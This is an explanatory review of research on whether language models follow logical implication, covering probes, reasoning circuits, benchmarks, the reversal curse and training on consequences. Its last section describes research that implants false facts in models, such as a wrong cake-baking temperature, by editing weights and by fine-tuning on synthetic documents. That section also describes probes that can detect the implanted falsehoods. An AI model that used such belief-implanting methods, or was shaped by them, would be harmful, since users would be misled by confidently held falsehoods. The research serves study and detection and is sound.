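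They therefore chose the sign of the push separately for each argument, by comparing the argument's hidden state with those of labelled training arguments and taking the majority label among the most similar ones. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. The comparison works like a probe whose prediction is then used to steer the model's answer, so the hidden states must have distinguished valid from invalid arguments better than the model's answers did without the push.

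But the training and test arguments shared a fixed set of logical forms, and recognising a familiar form is easier than working out whether a new one is valid. On a different test of deduction, the constant push raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Tracing an inference through the network

Some researchers study how a model reaches a conclusion by looking for circuits, which are small sets of components that together account for the model's behaviour on a task. Most of these components are attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head moves information between tokens in its own way.

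*A Implies B* (2024) studied how a language model solves problems with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The prompt also said that A and D were true and B was false, and asked for the truth value of C. After worked examples, the model had to write a short proof beginning with the relevant fact, "A is true". The researchers analysed the computation just before the model wrote the first token, "A". By that point the model must have found the rule about C and determined which of its two conditions was true.

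To see what each head contributes, they ran the model on a second prompt that asked about E instead of C. They then replaced a head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other proof's first token. In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of heads mattered:

1. Some heads find the relevant rule. One of them directs more than 85% of its attention to the C in "A or B implies C".
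2. Others carry information about the question and the rule to the position where the answer begins.
3. A third group looks up the facts. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the sentence that states the right fact.
4. The last group selects the answer, with one head giving about 80% of its attention to the letter that the model should write.

Thirteen attention heads were almost enough to produce the right answer. When the researchers fixed all other heads to their outputs for the question about E, the model kept 94% of its normal preference for the right token. When they also fixed any one of the four groups, it kept at most 17%. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B had similar groups. Gemma-2-27B also had heads that responded to the words "and" and "or" and affected the answer accordingly.

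This is good evidence that a model can go through several steps of an inference in a single pass, before it writes anything. But the three models were only 70% to 86% accurate on these problems, and the two smaller ones were tested only on the version with "or". To choose the first token, a model only had to find a condition of the right rule that was listed as true in the prompt. The analysis doesn't show whether the same heads would stop a model from reasoning backwards, from C to A. Because the problems used letters, they also didn't test whether a plausible conclusion would interfere with the inference.

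Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested for interference. They gave GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) incomplete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the score of the right continuation, C, with that of B. Early in the computation, some attention heads favour B because it followed "All A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises, and a head in layer 11 uses this to lower B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, and C's score overtakes B's.

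The model therefore gets the right answer partly by suppressing the wrong one, which differs from applying a rule about what "all" means. In any syllogism, the term that appears in both premises is absent from the conclusion, so suppressing a repeated word helps even if the model doesn't represent why the conclusion follows. The task also didn't let the model reject an argument.

Keeping only the circuit's heads preserved the model's performance when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or reworded "all … are" as "each … is". It also did so for arguments with true premises, such as those about men, humans and mortality. For arguments with false premises, such as "All people are blond", removing the circuit still lowered performance, but keeping only the circuit did not fully preserve it. Heads outside the circuit therefore matter more when the premises conflict with what the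 model has learned.

Another test changed the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether C or B is right. The change had no effect on average when the arguments used letters, but it roughly halved the odds of the right continuation over the wrong one when they used words. The effect with words varied greatly between arguments. Part of the process therefore works on form alone, but the meaning of the words affects the result.

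The circuit also doesn't cover all of syllogistic logic. Of 15 valid forms, it was both necessary and sufficient for five, and the model was more than 60% accurate on four of these. None of the four contains "no" or "not". On the ten forms that contain either word, the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%.

Small models have improved since GPT-2. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed all of the letter syllogisms, along with 99% of those with true premises and 90% of those with false premises. Kim and colleagues found a similar suppression of the repeated term in Llama-3.2-1B, and a variant in the Qwen models that acts at the last token. More heads contributed in larger versions of GPT-2, and in more complicated ways. The models were completing valid arguments, so these results can't be compared directly with the judgments that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied.

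### "If", "might", "must" and "probably"

*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) was the first large test of other everyday logical words, and it covered 29 models. In one valid pattern, the premises are "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was too" and "Sue wasn't at the wedding", and the conclusion is "Mary wasn't at the wedding". A similar but invalid pattern has the same first premise, but the second is "Sue was at the wedding" and the conclusion is "Mary was at the wedding". All the models made some basic mistakes, though fewer when they reasoned in writing before answering.

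Holliday and colleagues also replaced the ordinary words with invented ones, as in "the flugel was blimmed". A model's rate of "yes" answers to the nonsense version of a pattern correlated strongly (0.85) with its rate for the ordinary version. The models' answers therefore depended largely on form, even when relying on it led to wrong answers.

Later benchmarks found similar fallacies. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that starts from the rule that people who want to drive must have a licence, adds that you don't want to drive, and concludes that you don't need one. The conclusion sounds reasonable but doesn't follow, since you might need a licence for another reason.

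The 2026 results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 13 inference patterns with words such as "might", "must" and "probably". For example, if Savir and Ashwin will each probably be at a party, it doesn't follow that both will probably be there. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is only 36%. The researchers switched off chain of thought where they could.

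Half of the questions asked whether the conclusion followed ("plain" in the table), and half asked whether it did not follow ("negated"), which reversed the right answer. To expose models that favour "yes" or "no", the researchers averaged the accuracies for the cases where "yes" was right, did the same for "no", and used the lower average as the model's score, called the floor. Guessing gives 0.5, and always giving the same answer gives 0.

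| Model | Valid, plain | Invalid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, negated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 37.2% | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 49.1% | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 76.2% | 24.8% | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 71.0% | 23.9% | 0.455 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 87.8% | 0.095 |

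Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. A low floor is a fair measure of the smallest models, since Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to almost every question, but it understates the ability of the best ones. Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time on plain questions, whether or not the inference was valid, and its low floor comes from the negated questions.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the negated questions are ambiguous in English. "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" can invite agreement, so a "yes" may mean that he might. In an additional comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 78.5% accurate when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Gemma 4 31B scored about 100% when asked whether a conclusion was "valid" or "invalid", but 50% when asked whether it "does" or "does not" follow. Many of Gemma's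 errors therefore probably come from the wording of the question rather than from the argument.

A harder test is to change the rules of logic and see whether a model's answers change with them. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) used modal logic, which treats "necessarily" as "in every world accessible from this one" and "possibly" as "in some accessible world". For example, if a signal is active in the current world and access always works in both directions, then every accessible world has access to a world with an active signal, namely the current one. This conclusion doesn't follow if the only guarantees are that every world has access to itself and that any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one.

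In each of 160 pairs of problems, the argument stayed the same and only one such rule changed, which reversed the right answer. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both problems correctly. Random answers would score 25%, and giving the same answer to both problems would score 0%. A model that looked only at the rule could score 50%.

| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
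| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning first | 88.1% |

The DeepSeek models scored far below random guessing, so when they answered directly they must usually have given the same answer under both rules. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better, and most of its lost points came from answers in the wrong format. When both of its answers in a pair were readable, it was right 89.7% of the time.

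DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% with its reasoning mode off and 88.1% on the same prompts with it on. A poor direct answer therefore doesn't show that a model can't solve the problem. But the written reasoning was not always sound, and could rely on a rule that wasn't in the prompt.

### Long proofs in writing

By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs far longer and harder than any of these problems. Computers can check such proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) describes AI-written proofs from Anthropic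 and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

These proofs show that models can build long valid arguments. How plausible a statement sounds doesn't affect whether Lean accepts its proof, so a content effect can't help a faulty proof pass. A model also can't complete thousands of steps by favouring "yes" or by recognising one of a few dozen familiar forms.

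But a written proof reveals little about what happens within one pass through the network. Each pass has a fixed number of layers and produces one token. Later passes can read the intermediate results a model has written down, so the number of reasoning steps is not limited by the number of layers. The model can also try an approach and start again after reaching a contradiction.

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that this can make a large difference. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make a set of logical conditions true together. Take three conditions:

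- A or B
- not A, or B
- not A, or not B

A standard method is to guess a value and follow its consequences. If A is true, the second condition requires B to be true and the third requires it to be false. These contradict, so the method goes back and makes A false. The first condition then requires B to be true, and all three are satisfied. The paper constructs a transformer that carries out this kind of search correctly by writing out the steps, for any problem up to a chosen size. The researchers designed this network rather than training it, so the proof shows that the architecture can do the search but doesn't show whether a trained model would learn to.

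In such a search, each pass only has to make a small move, such as copying a condition or detecting that two values conflict. The finished solution may depend on thousands of these moves, and no single pass needs to represent that the conclusion follows from the original conditions. The same can be true of a mathematical proof, especially if a model can run Lean on its drafts and discard those that fail. Proofs are therefore good evidence about the whole process of writing and checking, but weaker evidence about hidden states. Qwen2.5-32B shows this difference on a small scale. It judged 94.6% of the syllogisms correctly after reasoning in writing, but when it answered at once, it rejected almost 40% of the valid syllogisms whose conclusions were false.

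## Whether facts learned in training bring their consequences

The tests of deduction so far put the premises in the prompt. A model that tracks implication in the other sense also holds what follows from facts it learned in training, such as facts about Paris, when the prompt doesn't mention those facts.

Real facts are a poor test of whether a model can infer the consequences of what it learned, because the training text probably states those consequences too. Researchers therefore usually invent facts, fine-tune a model on them, and ask it about a consequence without repeating the facts in the prompt. They also ask about the facts themselves to check that the model has learned them.

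*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal model as both coherent and complete. A complete model gives *Q* a high probability whenever it gives *P* a high probability and *P* implies *Q*. A model with both properties is closed under deduction. Ordinary training raises the probability of statements in the training text, but not necessarily of their consequences.

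### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models failed at one of the simplest inferences, which is that if Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities, 30 with the name always first and 30 with the description always first, each in 30 wordings. They also included a third group of facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

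| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. The pattern was the same for smaller versions of GPT-3, for Llama-7B, and with a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

When the prompt contained the fact, GPT-3 models with as few as 350 million parameters reversed it in 97% to 100% of cases. This was an easy test, because the model only had to copy the other half of a sentence it had just read. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made it harder by putting the whole dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model still chose the right name from four almost every time.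 A copy fine-tuned on the same data was almost never right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences. Part of the reversal curse therefore comes from which names a model has learned to produce, rather than from a failure of logic.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold personal information. Llama base models, which were not trained to withhold it, showed the same asymmetry.

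A model may fail to use a stored fact even when the question does not reverse it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorised biographies of invented people, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people. The models answered almost none of the questions about the other half correctly, unless the biographies had presented each person's facts in varied ways.

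### Reversals and syllogisms over invented terms

Lampinen and colleagues also used nonsense words, so that the model's earlier training couldn't help. After training on sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". This test doesn't require the model to retrieve a name, since both words appear in the question. A model with the training sentences in its prompt still did better than a fine-tuned one, but the gap was smaller than in the test with celebrities.

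For syllogisms, the training text gave two premises together, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model then had to pick the right statement about yomp and troff from six options (here "All troff are yomp"). The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but much worse than the model that had the premises in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some of the fine-tuned model's success came from association. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", the sentence "All X include Z" may simply be a likely continuation. The same association would give a wrong answer if the premises began with "some".

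Their largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, using real relations but invented words. For example, "gruds" stood for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset, probably because the model could also use related facts to infer the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, a separate sentence saying that eagles have wings makes it easier to answer that eagles are a type of bird. Putting the text in the prompt still worked better overall, although a smaller version of Gemini did better with fine-tuning on some inferences, including syllogisms. Both methods did poorly on categories for which the training text gave only the parent category.

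### Adding the consequences to the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion from a prompt, it can also write it down as further training data. In Akyürek and colleagues' deductive closure training, the model starts from a seed statement and writes other statements that follow from it or contradict it. It then estimates the probability that each one is true. The method selects the most probable logically consistent way of labelling the statements true or false, and fine-tunes the model on those labelled true.

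Suppose the seed is "Paris is in Japan", to which the model mistakenly gives a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.1 to a consequence, "Paris is in Asia", and 0.95 to a contradicting statement, "Paris is in France". If the seed is true, the consequence must be true and the contradicting statement false, so the best score is

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.003.

If the seed is false, the other two can take their more probable values:

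0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342.

The method therefore rejects the seed. With seeds that Llama-2-7B wrote itself, the method raised the model's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached only 77.5%.

To teach the model a new fact, the researchers label the seed statement true from the start. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", Llama-2-7B answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly. Adding the facts' consequences to the training data raised this to 48.3%, while accuracy in the trained direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For people and their descriptions, accuracy on reversed questions rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other. Other questions required the model to combine an invented change to a real fact with other knowledge. The best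 variants of the method raised accuracy on these from 0.7% to 41.7% when the model was taught ten changes, but only from 4.1% to 15.4% when it was taught a thousand.

Lampinen and colleagues used a broader version of this remedy. They gave the model its whole training set and asked it to write out what followed from each document in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the training set plus these inferences, which drew on no new source of information, gave nearly perfect results on the celebrity reversals and often worked better than putting the original text in the prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a more mechanical method, training models on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping units such as names intact.

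A model trained in these ways may simply recall a conclusion that is now in its training data. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with a second set of facts without added consequences. On these facts, a model trained on the consequences added to the first set did no better than one with ordinary fine-tuning. The extra data had taught it particular conclusions rather than how to draw conclusions in general.

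### Where and when a model stores a fact

Language models can infer some consequences of new facts after fine-tuning on the facts alone. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt taught OLMo-7B where 20 invented people live, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, which combines the new fact with one it already knew. In a second dataset, the new fact was the second step of the inference instead of the first. The new facts linked cities to people, and each question named a landmark and asked for the person linked to its city.

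Feng and colleagues explain this with "extractive structures". Some components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components turn the question into an input that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer. Earlier research suggests that models look up the two steps in order, so the fact for the first step must be available before later layers look up the second.

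To test this, the researchers undid the changes to some layers after training, or kept those layers fixed during training. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5. "Early" means the first two thirds of the layers.

| Layers changed | First step: new fact | First step: consequence | Second step: new fact | Second step: consequence |
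|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Early changes undone | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Late changes undone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Early layers fixed in training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Late layers fixed in training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

In the fourth row, which is the most informative, the early layers were fixed. The model stored John Doe's city in the late layers and recalled it perfectly, but it mostly couldn't infer the language. So a model can recall a fact well without being able to use it in an inference.

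The order of training matters too. Feng and colleagues invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and paired each city with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model on facts and consequences for 80 people, then on only the facts about 20 new people. The model could infer the new people's animals if the facts about the first 80 had come before the consequences or been mixed with them, but not if all the consequences had come first. It learned all the training sentences whatever their order. The order probably matters because a model can learn to derive a consequence from a fact if it has already learned the fact when it is trained on the consequence, but otherwise can only memorise the consequence.

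If so, the ability to derive consequences should be partly separable from the facts. Let *W*(facts) be the model's weights after it learns the facts and *W*(facts, consequences) the weights after it then learns the consequences. The researchers took the difference,

*W*(facts, consequences) − *W*(facts),

and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the right animals for these new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, although the copy had never seen them. The rank of the original animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the difference contained some memorised answers as well. This is good evidence that the model had learned a procedure for reading stored facts, but it covers only this pair of relations.

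The form in which a model stores its older knowledge may also matter. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave the answers to known questions arbitrary labels, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They taught models the labels for some places as part of a fictional novel, without explaining the rule. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should then give "crab" for Munich. This is generalisation from examples rather than strict entailment, but it also requires the model to build on facts it has stored.

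Across 70 relations, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning. The model's recall of those answers was a weaker predictor. The correlation remained at 0.70 to 0.82 after controls for recall, dataset size and how common the subjects were in training text. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, the mistake tended to match an answer that the probe ranked highly. The result suggests that a model's ability to build on a fact is related to how well a probe can read it, but it doesn't establish a cause because the researchers didn't alter how readable the facts were.

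### Why direct reversal is so difficult

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse comes from the way models learn. Training on "A is B" improves a model's prediction of B given A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but improving that prediction doesn't require adding information about A to the representation of B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports the idea that the training objective matters. On one reversal task, the GLM model, which learns by filling gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy, while Llama reached 0%. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

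*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes that transformers fail to bind different representations of the same thing. A model represents a person in its early layers when it reads the name, and in its late layers when it is about to write the name. If these representations have little in common, what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer ("Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone") won't help when her name appears in a question.

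Researchers trained small transformers in which each person was a single symbol with its own vector. The training data gave both directions of each relation for one group of people and only one direction for another. On the reversals missing from training, the average of 1/rank of the correct answer was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When people instead had two-token names, with each token shared by ten people, ordinary transformers got 0.0% of reversals right.

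Wang and Sun think overlap between names is a second cause. Let *a* and *b* be the representations of two people, and α and β the activity of the neurons that produce them. If *L* is the loss and η the size of the training step, then *b* changes by

Δ*b* = −η|β|² ∂*L*/∂*b* − η(α · β) ∂*L*/∂*a*.

The first term is what the model should learn about *b*. The second is interference from *a*, which vanishes only if α · β is 0. Learning about Tom Smith could therefore disturb what the model stores about Tom Jones.

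A redesigned network that predicted representations of people instead of words learned many of the reversals. It did worse when more people shared a name, and better with a memory layer that kept similar names apart. The researchers had to specify where in the network each person's representation would be, so the design isn't a general solution. The experiment also doesn't show how much each problem contributes to the reversal curse in large language models.

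Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary architecture but added identity bridges to the training data. These are sentences that link a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They add no information about who is married to whom, but they can change which solution the model learns.

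Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer that stores its links between people in a matrix. Training tends towards a matrix with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A simplified case with one couple shows why this matters. Suppose that every link the training data requires has strength 1, and let *x* be the strength of the link from Bob back to Alice, which no sentence requires. For a 2×2 matrix,

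nuclear norm = √(sum of squared entries + 2|determinant|).

If the only required link is from Alice to her husband Bob, the norm is 1 + |*x*|. This is smallest when *x* is 0, so the network stores no reverse link. Identity bridges also require links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob, and the norm becomes

√(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|).

This equals about 2.24 when *x* is 0 but falls to its minimum of 2 when *x* is 1, so the simplest matrix that fits the data now contains the reverse link. The proof also assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites and that each person is a single token.

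In a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, the plain identity sentences did not work. Ma and colleagues had to train it on three kinds of question and answer for each of 100 invented couples:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is?" then rose from about 0% to about 50%. The second question adds no new fact, but it trains the model to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of someone it can identify as Bob. The model only has to treat "Bob" like "Alice's husband", which is easier than inferring the reverse from "Alice's husband is Bob" alone.

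The model also learned a shortcut from the same question. The answer repeats the name after "The wife of", so the model sometimes answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also depended on name length. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that reversal is much easier when each person is a single symbol.

### Reasoning over stored facts

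Models can also derive consequences when they answer, by first writing down what they remember. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then showed it examples of reasoning that recalled relevant facts and combined them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

The trained model did nearly as well on syllogisms as a model that had the whole training set in its prompt. It performed about as well on the second set of facts, which it had not practiced reasoning about. The two sets had a similar structure, so the model had learned to apply familiar kinds of inference to new facts, but not necessarily to make new kinds.

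Written reasoning helped less with direct reversals, where the model could answer only by inverting a stored fact. It still did much worse than the model with the facts in its prompt. On the celebrity dataset, the reasoning model found some of the names, while a model with ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question.

In one example, the model had to name a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled people one at a time, along with their descriptions, and compared each description with the question. Each recall went from name to description, the direction used in training, so the model didn't have to reverse anything. The search works only if the model produces the right name, so the researchers had trained it to produce random names from the dataset. It can also fail if the model recalls a description incorrectly. This method is feasible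 for 120 names, but not for everyone in a model's training data.

A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly and still fail to give directly something that follows from it in one step. But it can often work out the consequence by writing down the stored premises and reasoning from them as it would from a prompt.

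## What happens when a model is trained on a false fact

The reversal curse shows that a model can learn a fact without learning even its simplest consequences. False facts are a harder test of whether a model's knowledge is connected, because they also conflict with what it has already stored. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. If the model's knowledge is connected, it should either adjust its recipes, safety advice and estimate of how fast ovens wear out to fit the new temperature, or detect the conflict with everything else it has stored about baking and treat the claim as false. A model that stores its facts separately would answer "450°F" when asked for the temperature, but its other answers would stay the same.

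### Three ways to implant a falsehood

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 24 false facts, mostly on the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B. They sorted the facts into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
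| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022. |
| Event after it ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. |

The cake fact is in the egregious group, and it came with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

The first of the three methods the researchers compared was to put the claim in the instructions at the start of the conversation. A Claude model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second method, AlphaEdit, finds a layer that links a subject (the best temperature for baking cakes) to an object (350°F), then directly edits the weights so that the same subject leads to 450°F.

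The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on generated documents that all assume the chosen fact. For each fact, the researchers described a world in which it is true, and a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts set in that world. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each generated document. Without these two steps, the fine-tuned model brought up the fact in conversations where it didn't belong.

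### From a recipe to a maintenance budget

The tests of generality move step by step away from the implanted fact. For cakes, they look like this:

| Test | Request | How the false temperature could show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | At what temperature should a cake bake? | The answer is 450°F. |
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe. | The cake setting is 450°F. |
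| Consequence | Discuss temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery. | The rules assume hotter ovens. |
| Estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. | Ovens wear out sooner, so costs are higher. |

Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models that were prompted with the false facts or trained on synthetic documents about them used those facts in all three indirect tests, though less often in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing did badly, because it often implanted one aspect of a fact and left the rest of the model's answers unchanged.

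In one example of this difference, the false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, and the models had to estimate how much tuition certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance collect. The model trained on documents estimated about $66 million and cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand. The prompted model also mentioned the effect but estimated $23 million. The edited model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million.

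Single estimates vary for many reasons, so the totals mean little. The first answer is more revealing because it repeated specific claims from the description behind its training documents, including one about an invented Stanford scientist's brain scans. The documents spelled out much of what would follow from the fact, so a model could repeat those consequences without deriving them. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this when they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how much they differed from one another. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on the indirect tests.

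This agrees with the earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a fact's written-out consequences helped more than fine-tuning on the fact alone. But the models had learned more than particular sentences, since they gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though the training documents were all in English.

### Holding on under challenge

A model could also use a false fact while only pretending to believe it. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

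Prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged, while models trained on documents mostly kept repeating it, except for some of the egregious facts. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. When told to rely on common sense, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, but the fine-tuned model repeated the false result, including the invented margin of 52% to 48%.

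Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. One answer mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes and compared the two temperatures, but still settled on 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious facts, but towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

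Authoritative evidence had a larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the fine-tuned models often dropped the false one. But the original model accepted the false account about as readily when the search returned that instead. The result is therefore stronger evidence that context influences a model's answers than that the fine-tuned models had hidden doubts about the false account.

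Acceptance was also uneven within a single model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated it. A model with a connected picture of the world should not both apply the law and identify it as false.

### Two kinds of probe that disagree

Slocum and colleagues next tested whether hidden states represent the implanted facts as true. They trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements about which categories real things belong to, such as whether an airline is a company, and applied it to pairs of answers like "350°F" and "450°F". They counted an implanted fact as a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

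By this measure, both prompting and synthetic documents succeeded with all but the most egregious facts in most cases. But the prompted models, unlike those trained on documents, abandoned the same facts when challenged. Telling the models to scrutinise what they had learned also lowered the probe's acceptance rate more for prompted facts than for facts learned from documents. The probe's result on prompted facts therefore depended partly on the conversation, just as premises shifted a probe's scores in the earlier experiments.

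The researchers then ran a stricter test of whether any single direction could expose the falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on labelled statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They included implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting which subjects had appeared in the fine-tuning. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all of the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five earlier ones.

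An invented example shows how both probes can work on the same hidden states. Suppose each state has two numbers:

| Statement | Hidden state | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary truth | (3, 1) | 20 | 1 |
| An ordinary falsehood | (−3, −1) | −20 | −1 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F (implanted) | (3, −1) | 16 | −1 |
| Cakes bake at 350°F | (−3, 1) | −16 | 1 |

The ordinary probe is the difference of means from the first two rows, (6, 2). It depends mainly on the first number, which fine-tuning has reversed for cakes. The stricter probe, (0, 1), was trained with implanted falsehoods labelled false and uses only the second number. The two numbers always agree on ordinary statements, so no amount of such data could show which one the ordinary probe should use.

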